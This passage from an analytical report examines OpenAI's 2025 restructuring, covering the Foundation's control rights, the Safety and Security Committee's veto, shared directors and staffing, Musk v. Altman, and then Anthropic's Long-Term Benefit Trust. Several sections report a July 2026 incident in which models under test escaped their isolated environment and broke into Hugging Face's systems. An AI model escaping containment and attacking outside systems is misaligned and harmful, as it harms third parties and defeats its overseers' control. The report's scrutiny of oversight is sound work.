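This history counts against the view that legal power is enough by itself. In December 2024 the nonprofit's board had about as much power over the business as the law can give an overseer, and it planned to give up most of that power. The nonprofit kept much of it because two public officials could object.

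The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the new structure with the old one.

| | Capped-profit structure, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes, in every decision | No | Yes, but only on safety and security |
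| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Wide, because the nonprofit controlled everything | Almost none over the business | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if OpenAI builds it | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No provision | No special right for the nonprofit |

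### The power to appoint and remove directors

The terms the attorneys general obtained are in two documents, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's statement of no objection. The two have nearly the same contents and are known together as the restructuring agreements.

The Foundation's special voting rights come from shares called Class N and last as long as it holds them. Its board can appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or amend its governance guidelines. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares or, with narrow exceptions, to create any other stock that votes on directors. Without this last requirement, the company could issue new voting shares until the Foundation's vote no longer counted.

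Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but other shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found a provision in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This threat is fairly weak at present, because if the Foundation opposed a dismissal with the 26% stake it held at closing, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Dismissals would become easier if the Foundation's stake shrank.

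A more serious weakness is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N shares. The directors must act for the mission, but most of them also sit on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if those directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's nominal control would be close to meaningless, and the special shares would mainly protect the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

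When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive in 2023, although the dismissal lasted only days. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has since testified that the committee formally requested delays to two models.

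### The duty to consider only the mission

Directors of a PBC must balance its public benefit against stockholders' interests, even if a charity appointed them. The May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, which the law professor Michael Dorff co-signed, points out that the nonprofit could dismiss a board for putting profit first, but the new directors would have the same balancing duty in the same circumstances and might feel bound to make the same choice.

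The attorneys general dealt with this problem only for decisions on safety and security. On those issues, the PBC's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The PBC cannot amend that part of the certificate without the Foundation's approval. The safety clause is probably the best one in the agreements for supporters of the view, because a director who trades safety for revenue is breaking a legal duty.

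The clause's scope is uncertain because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as "safety and security". The memorandum includes everything that the SSC does but does not define the term further. Releasing a powerful model surely counts, but lobbying against a safety law may not. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of the restructuring's first year, asked whether the SSC had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum also has no procedure for deciding whether a borderline decision is a safety and security matter. If the PBC's board treats such a decision as ordinary business, the directors go back to balancing.

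The mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is also very broad, and OpenAI has long argued that it must stay at the front of the field to achieve it. Its charter, a statement of principles from before the restructuring, states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. The lawyers argued in their 2025 letter that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would end up controlling the technology. A director who accepts this argument could consider only the mission and still vote to release a model early. The clause rules out profit as a reason for haste but not competition, and in practice the two will often lead to the same decision.

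This makes a breach very hard to prove. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain cites the incident in rating OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty. The incident is good evidence that something went wrong with OpenAI's safety decisions, but the clause regulates the directors' reasons, and the incident is weak evidence of those. Establishing them would probably take board minutes or internal messages.

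### The Safety and Security Committee's veto

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the SSC must remain a committee of the Foundation's board. The PBC and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so its members can act on their judgement alone, without having to show that the company has broken its own rules.

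But the public cannot read the documents that define this power. The memorandum bases the approval right on "current practice" before the restructuring, and the committee's authority on a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendment, so at least one outsider can check it.

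The Hugging Face incident shows why the wording matters. It happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The committee's general remit covers both developing and deploying models, which suggests that it could have intervened in the testing. But whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to run or resume those tests depends on the unpublished contract.

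OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and that the framework did not mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment. A staff member who followed it exactly might not have known that the committee had a veto. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

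### Rules about who sits on the boards

The agreements require the SSC's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's, but the memorandum does not stop the committee's other members from sitting on both. Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors receive. This access largely solves the common problem of outside overseers learning about a decision only after the company has made it.

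Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who served only on its board. On 9 September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board and the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical assessment of the deal's first year, accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

It arguably met the Delaware terms more clearly than the Californian ones. The Delaware terms call for two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. The memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director who will serve only there, and OpenAI had described an existing director who would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano was new, so nobody had to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI had also appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July, so the number of shared directors has risen since the restructuring,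 from seven out of eight to nine out of eleven.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. He wants the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", a much more demanding standard than this view sets.

The PBC's board must also have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, which is easy to check because Sam Altman is the only executive on the board. They must also have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides whether they meet this condition, so it can count a director as independent even if the director's other company does business with OpenAI.

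Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on the duties they owe to each, so that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. This is slightly odd, because an officer of the business helps teach its overseers when to overrule it. A yearly course seems unlikely to change a director's loyalties much, although it would make it harder for a director to claim ignorance in court.

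### Reports, notice and a sale of shares to the public

At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report that demonstrates progress towards the mission. Delaware law does not require PBCs to report to the public, so the attorneys general obtained more than the law already required. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, according to Not For Private Gain, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no minimum contents for the report, so a list of the company's achievements might satisfy the requirement.

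The Foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out required information does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The clause gives the attorney general no explicit veto, so an attorney general who opposed a proposal would have about three weeks to persuade the Foundation to drop it or prepare to sue.

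Notice could soon matter, because OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's control should survive on paper, since an ordinary share sale would not change the Class N rights, and creating a new class of stock that votes on directors would generally need the Foundation's consent. But investors or their advisers could ask for changes as a condition of buying, as they did in 2024, and the Foundation could agree. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will continue after a sale. Even if both continue, new shares would probably reduce the Foundation's percentage stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

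### Who can enforce the terms

The attorneys general are the main enforcers. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and terminating it requires both sides' written agreement. Both attorneys general also have general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.

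The same group thinks the attorneys general have less formal authority since the restructuring, because the nonprofit they supervise no longer manages the business. But they may supervise OpenAI more closely in practice, since they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

Still, the memorandum is fairly lenient and sets no penalties. Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on information that OpenAI supplied, and he reserved his rights in case it was wrong. But unwinding a completed restructuring would be extremely disruptive, and a court would more likely order OpenAI to comply. The nonprofit is also supposed to control OpenAI's operating company, yet a deputy general counsel of that company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

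Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the agreements. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, which may be the first sign of how actively the state will use its powers.

Other people have few ways to enforce these duties. Stockholders with a large enough stake can sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit, but Not For Private Gain said in May 2025 that there were no known reported cases of this. The Foundation's stake is easily large enough, but most of its directors would have to approve a lawsuit about their own conduct on the PBC's board. Members of the public are not parties to the agreements. A private person can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf, but Bonta's office refused Elon Musk's request in April 2025.

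### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk also sued in his own right in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. He had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. His claims at trial included breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He accused Microsoft of helping the other defendants. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions.

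The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the time limit was three years. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) explains that the jury's role was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely. Microsoft won on the same ground.

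The verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces, contained only questions about timing. No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke their duties to the nonprofit, and the case did not test the 2025 agreements. Both sides have read more into the verdict than it contains. William Savitt, who represented OpenAI at the trial and had signed the 2025 letter to Bonta, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk called the ruling a technicality and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

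Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Because the judge dismissed the claims as filed too late, an appeal would mainly concern when the three-year filing period began. If Musk won, the most likely result would be another trial.

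## The view that shared people and money make one enterprise: the factors applied to OpenAI

Whoever holds a power under the restructuring agreements needs information to use it. Before the SSC can halt a release, someone has to tell its members that the release is coming, what the tests found and whether the tests were reliable. If everyone who could tell them works for the company, the company largely decides when the committee uses its veto, even if nobody lies to it. On this view, formal powers have little effect when their holder has no people, money or information of its own, and two bodies that share all of these are one enterprise, whatever their documents provide.

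Critics of OpenAI who hold this view want different remedies. In April 2025, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI petitioned Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets moved to a separate nonprofit with "a genuinely independent board of directors" (*Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). The precedent was California's health care conversions of the 1990s, when regulators required nonprofit health providers that became businesses to fund independent foundations with the full value of their assets. Such a foundation would be fully separate from OpenAI but might have no power over it.

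Not For Private Gain calls for the nonprofit to keep its control and to get the staff, chief executive and lawyers it would need to exercise that control. This proposal is harder for OpenAI to dismiss because it keeps the attorneys general's basic design and questions only whether the charity is equipped to carry it out.

Outsiders can check a fair amount of this using the factors courts use. The best evidence for the capped-profit years is the nonprofit's tax returns. For the Foundation, the best evidence is announcements, testimony from *Musk v. Altman* and press reports on its first tax return since the restructuring.

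### The governing board

Until October 2025, OpenAI effectively had only one board. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit called itself "the governing body for all of OpenAI". It had three directors at the end of that year. According to its return for 2024, it had nine at the end of that year and counted all of them except Altman as independent.

The restructuring created a second board with nearly the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend its meetings as non-voting observers. The OpenAI Foundation announced the July 2026 appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in a single notice. In it, the Foundation praised their experience of technology and financial services, then added that they "also bring perspectives that will strengthen the work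 of the Foundation". The wording suggests that OpenAI was looking primarily for company directors.

This factor points strongly towards one enterprise, even though courts usually excuse shared directors. It would help to know whether the two boards meet separately, with separate papers, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, but OpenAI has published none of this. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to describe occasions when the shared directors' two duties conflicted, and what the directors decided.

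### Staff

OpenAI's nonprofit had almost no staff during the capped-profit years. It reported two employees and no salaries in 2023, and one employee and total payroll costs of $14,076 in 2024. Nearly all of that went to one person, its treasurer and secretary, who worked about ten hours a week for the nonprofit and thirty for related companies. The nonprofit therefore got about a quarter of this person's working time but paid only about 7% of their total pay. A related company set the salary under its own standard practices, and this kind of control usually counts most in labour law.

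Altman was president and chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the nonprofit's 2024 return, he worked about five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for the business. He signed that return for the nonprofit on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring closed, still using both titles.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, including a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold. It said at the time that it was also looking for an executive director. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), published in June, called this "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made". The post still appears to be empty in early December. The Foundation's announcements since Christiano's appointment concern grants and programmes,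 and none names a chief executive.

Three of the five staff members whom Inside Philanthropy profiled had worked at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme on making society resilient to AI, moved directly from the company. Anna Makanju had been its vice president of global impact. The count slightly overstates the connection, because the third, Arnold, was an early employee who later went to Oracle and Dropbox. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and has not worked at OpenAI.

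All of these people make grants, run programmes or manage the organisation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anybody at the Foundation works on overseeing the PBC. That doesn't prove that the SSC has no help, because a charity need not announce every analyst it hires and the PBC may have lent the committee some employees. But the Foundation has been recruiting publicly for months. It has advertised a job in San Francisco for an engineer to help charities use AI, and another notice appealed to scientists, grantmakers and "operators". If it were also building a team to examine OpenAI's models, it would have little reason to keep that quiet.

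Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics their best evidence at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He said the PBC was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit was never meant to do safety research, and that part of Taylor's answer was reasonable, since a body can oversee safety work without doing it. The group objects to the rest of his answer because the restructuring agreements make a committee of the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety. One reply under questioning is weak evidence of what Taylor believes, but he was describing a body he chairs and left out its most important function.

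### Money

OpenAI's nonprofit had $14.7 million in assets at the end of 2024, nearly all of it cash. That year it gave away $7.6 million and spent about $103,000 on running itself. The business allocated it no income that year, and the EyesOnOpenAI petition estimated that the nonprofit would receive no profits for years and then at most 2% of them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's advisory board, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, recommended that the company significantly increase the nonprofit's resources.

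The business also paid the nonprofit's directors. Each of the eight outside directors received between about $53,000 and $144,000 for 2024, all of it from related organisations. The same return lists zero hours of work for those organisations. The payments are clear evidence that the two bodies' finances were intertwined, whether or not they affected anyone's judgement.

The restructuring took the Foundation from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI, plus rights to another $26.8 billion of OpenAI shares, by the end of the year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from The New York Times, which obtained the Foundation's 2025 tax filing. These holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

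The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of what it owned at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its stake for only two months and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Nearly all of the money came from one programme, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported in early December. Giving has since sped up. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese report on the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

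American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to it because, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, it still qualifies as a public charity. So the law doesn't force it to sell shares, and it can remain almost entirely invested in the company it oversees.

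By the courts' usual standard, this wealth is evidence that the Foundation is separate, since it could easily pay its own debts. It also means the Foundation can't blame a lack of money for its lack of oversight staff. Hiring twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million, about 2% of the grants it approved over those eight months. But the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If delaying a model reduced that value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than all the grants it approved in that time.

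Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the charity pays for things that the company would otherwise buy. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, also founding partners, appear to have contributed from their businesses. One donation to a worthwhile cause is weak evidence that the charity is paying the company's expenses. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake could matter much more. OpenAI has not clarified whether its own contribution would be new shares, which would dilute every owner, or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's.

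The press reports on the 2025 filing don't explain who now pays the directors, or how a charity that started the year with $14 million in cash funded $41 million in grants.

### Premises and services

In 2024 the nonprofit gave the same address as OpenAI's main operating companies, 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco. It spent nothing on rent, insurance or information technology. It reported that related organisations performed services for it, shared their facilities with it and reimbursed some of its expenses. In these respects it resembled T.P., the company in the Maine paper-mill case that had no space or staff of its own.

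The charity also reported spending nothing on lawyers in the year of the plan to end its control of the business, when it needed legal advice on whether to agree and what to ask for in exchange. Unless it had no lawyers or they worked for free, someone else paid them, most likely the business on the other side of the deal. The return doesn't identify the lawyers or their clients. Their advice may have been independent, but a company that chooses and pays a charity's lawyers has some influence over what the charity thinks it can refuse.

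Since the restructuring, a contract called the Support and Services Agreement has required the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the personnel and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. OpenAI has not published the agreement. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with this commitment because the Foundation has no chief executive and no known oversight staff. *OpenAI Report Card* raises the same doubt about the SSC's resources. Both infer what the PBC provides from visible results, and the agreement might be more generous than those results suggest.

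The terms of the help matter more than the amount. Suppose the PBC lends the committee two engineers to examine a new model. The committee has something close to its own staff if the engineers report to Kolter, can keep their findings from management and cannot lose their jobs over them. It gains very little if they still report to the head of the team that built the model. The agreement may set these terms, or it may cover only payroll, computers and desks.

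It is also not publicly known whether the Foundation has its own office. In 2024 the nonprofit had only a page on OpenAI's website. The Foundation now has its own site, but that is about the easiest form of separation to arrange.

### Day-to-day decisions

In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit counted the business's work among its own achievements. It listed early research on the video model Sora, the free release of the reasoning model o1-mini and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, all accomplished "through its control" of the for-profit companies. The nonprofit had one part-time employee and didn't do any of this work itself. Its board had the legal right to run the business, but the company's managers made the ordinary decisions.

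Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The SSC then reviews the release. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had also delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had objected.

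Kolter's testimony is the best evidence against the critics. A committee of part-time directors with no publicly known staff noticed gaps in what the company had given it and made the company wait. The testimony would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had disclosed which models Kolter meant, what was missing and how long the delays lasted. His description could fit either a two-day wait for a missing chart or a two-month wait over a serious hazard.

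The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a better test, because the individual decisions are known. According to Not For Private Gain's review, on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed.

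Company employees made both decisions, to carry on and then to resume, and both were clearly about safety and security. Whether anyone told the SSC at the time is not public. If its members knew and said nothing, they share the responsibility. If they didn't know, the committee's powers were irrelevant during the most serious safety failure since the restructuring. OpenAI says the SSC is now overseeing the investigation. That oversight will again depend heavily on the company's records and staff.

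### The factors together

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's nonprofit and its business are one enterprise. The table is this report's own application of the factors.

| Factor | Capped-profit years | Foundation since October 2025 | Which way it points now | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board | One board for everything | 9 of 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board | Strongly towards one enterprise | Whether the boards meet separately or have separate lawyers |
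| Staff | One or two employees; in 2024 a related company set the pay | Full-time staff since March 2026, but none known to work on oversight | Two bodies for grantmaking, probably one for oversight | Whether PBC employees assist the SSC, and whom they answer to |
| Money | $14.7 million at the end of 2024; the business paid the directors | About $167 billion, almost all in OpenAI | Two bodies, with closely tied fortunes | Who pays the directors; where the cash for grants comes from |
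| Premises and services | Same address, no rent, no legal fees | Free personnel and resources from the PBC | Probably towards one | The Support and Services Agreement; office arrangements |
| Day-to-day decisions | Company managers, under the nonprofit's board | Company staff, with some delays at the SSC's request | Mixed | What the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack; details of the delays |

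In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit and its business would very probably have counted as one employer under the single-employer test. They shared management and an address, and the business set the pay of the nonprofit's only employee. The case is weaker today because the Foundation hires its own staff for work the company doesn't do. Veil piercing would have been difficult even in 2024, because the nonprofit kept minutes, had a conflict-of-interest policy and an audit committee, and was certainly not a sham.

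The critics' own reviews are also mixed. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It found three cases of potential noncompliance but no definite breach. *OpenAI Report Card*, from October, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The critics therefore object mostly to what the agreements permit. The agreements allow nine people to sit on both boards and largely let the two bodies decide how much help the overseer reasonably needs.

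The two reviews disagree about whether OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The report card says it did, and the nonprofit's tax returns support this. The 2023 return described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2024 return omits "safely". Not For Private Gain rates the mission as unchanged, which is also reasonable because it was checking whether OpenAI had kept to the agreements, and they use the wording without "safely".

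### Which body runs the other

Shared directors and a shared address don't show which body is in charge, so finding the direction takes other evidence.

Some facts support treating the charity as separate. The Foundation can appoint and dismiss the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), but the PBC has no such power over the Foundation's directors. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed model releases. Of the nine directors who sit on both boards, only Altman manages the business.

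On the other side, Altman was chief executive of both the company and the charity until at least late 2025. Business Today (2026) reports that he publicly outlined the appointments when the Foundation named its first leaders in March 2026. As a director of the Foundation, he is entitled to speak about it, but the head of a company does not usually introduce the senior staff of the charity that oversees him. More importantly, the EyesOnOpenAI petition argues that under the plan of December 2024, the nonprofit's board was letting the company's business interests determine the nonprofit's own structure, which a charity that was really in charge would hardly have allowed.

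In oversight, the Foundation depends on the PBC far more than the PBC depends on the Foundation. If the PBC stopped supplying people and information, the Foundation could still make grants, but the SSC would know very little about the models it is supposed to review. If the Foundation's entire staff resigned, grants would stop, but OpenAI could still release its next model on schedule.

One group of directors probably runs both the Foundation and the company, and learns most of what it knows about safety from the company's employees. This is more likely than the company's managers giving the Foundation orders. The directors have the legal power and now the money to insist on other sources of information, but there is no public sign that they have done so.

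### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI defends the shared directors mainly by arguing that they avoid fragmented governance. Two boards with different members might give the managers contradictory instructions, and a charity's board that met only to discuss grants would know little about AI. Directors who also sit on the PBC's board hear about products, budgets and accidents as they come up.

The point about information is sound, but it doesn't require shared directors, since Kolter and Christiano can get the same information by attending meetings as observers. A board seat also doesn't guarantee that a director learns what matters. The nonprofit's board governed the business directly in 2023, and according to the EyesOnOpenAI petition, it dismissed Altman partly because he had misled it about safety processes and had not disclosed key financial information. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week to discover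 that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, so its managers could not have told the directors any sooner.

Fragmented governance is partly the purpose of having an overseer. If the SSC halts a release that the PBC's board wants, OpenAI's governance will be divided until the disagreement ends. Constant quarrels over ordinary business would do real harm, but the Foundation could leave such business to the PBC and still have its own majority for safety decisions.

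Free services are also normal in corporate groups. Parents and subsidiaries commonly share accountants, lawyers and offices, and courts give this little weight. Free help is better for a charity than help it has to pay for. The nonprofit explained in its 2024 return that its contracts with the business had to be on ordinary commercial terms or better, to safeguard its charitable status.

But courts treat shared services as harmless because they are asking who should pay a debt. For oversight, who runs the Foundation's payroll matters much less than who analyses a model for the SSC, or who advises the Foundation on whether it can refuse something the PBC wants. In most groups, the parent also doesn't rely on the subsidiary's employees to tell it when to overrule the subsidiary. OpenAI could publish the Support and Services Agreement to show which kinds of help it covers, without changing anything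 else.

One reply is that a charity that controls a business has to be closely integrated with it. The law gives this some support, since a charity that goes into business with for-profit partners can lose its tax exemption if it gives up control of the venture to them. EyesOnOpenAI's own petition cites two tax cases on this point, *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999) and *St. David's* (2003). OpenAI has also said that by keeping both its equity and its control, the Foundation can increase its giving as the company succeeds, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

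These cases are a problem for critics who want a complete separation, since a charity that had nothing to do with OpenAI could hardly control it. But the cases require control, which does not depend on shared people. GE Capital had great power over CompTech without sharing any officers or directors with it. GE Capital's own employees read CompTech's figures and judged its prospects for themselves. The Foundation could do something similar without giving up any of its powers over the PBC. It could hire a chief executive who knows about AI safety, a few technical staff who answer to the SSC, and a lawyer who works for no one else.

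## The view that overseers need no financial stake: Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Having its own staff and lawyers would help the OpenAI Foundation judge the company for itself, but every delay to a model could still make the foundation poorer. People who hold the third view see this conflict of interest as the main problem. They want overseers who gain nothing from the company's profits to pick its directors.

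Anthropic made this case in 2023, when it explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Directors answer to stockholders and often receive shares as pay, so they have a strong incentive to put stockholders' returns first. The general public would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe, but unlike customers, workers and suppliers, it has no contract with an AI company and can't protect itself by bargaining.

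Anthropic changed who elects the directors. If trustees with no money in the company choose most of the board, most directors no longer owe their seats to investors. The trustees can still talk to executives regularly, advise them and get on well with them. Restricting only financial stakes is practical because people who understand AI well tend to know others who work at AI companies, and because it is much easier to check whether someone owns shares than whether they are too friendly with the chief executive.

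### How the trust works

The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first major funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers as a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as Anthropic. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances profit with that purpose.

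The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. At first the trust could elect only a minority of directors, but that proportion grew as Anthropic reached time and funding milestones. The trust now holds a single Class T share. That share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post on the company's charter, lists three directors the trust had elected by early October: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president;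 and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

While one of the trust's four seats was empty, the board had three directors on each side and could tie, and the charter generally lets the chief executive break ties. The trust was entitled to appoint a majority but didn't have one until it filled that seat. Even with all four seats filled, the trust's directors can outvote the others only if they all agree.

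The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. They may not own Anthropic stock, and Anthropic describes them as independent of its management and investors. The ban on owning stock does not rule out a fee from the company.

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. One seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer a trustee.

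Anthropic must also notify the trust in advance of certain steps that could significantly change the company. The examples in loops are handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they elected, or to replace them, before a deal closes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which is probably too strong. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the trust has a right to know about these steps, but the board decides whether to stop them.

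### The founders' share and the other classes

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share offering lists five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
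| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

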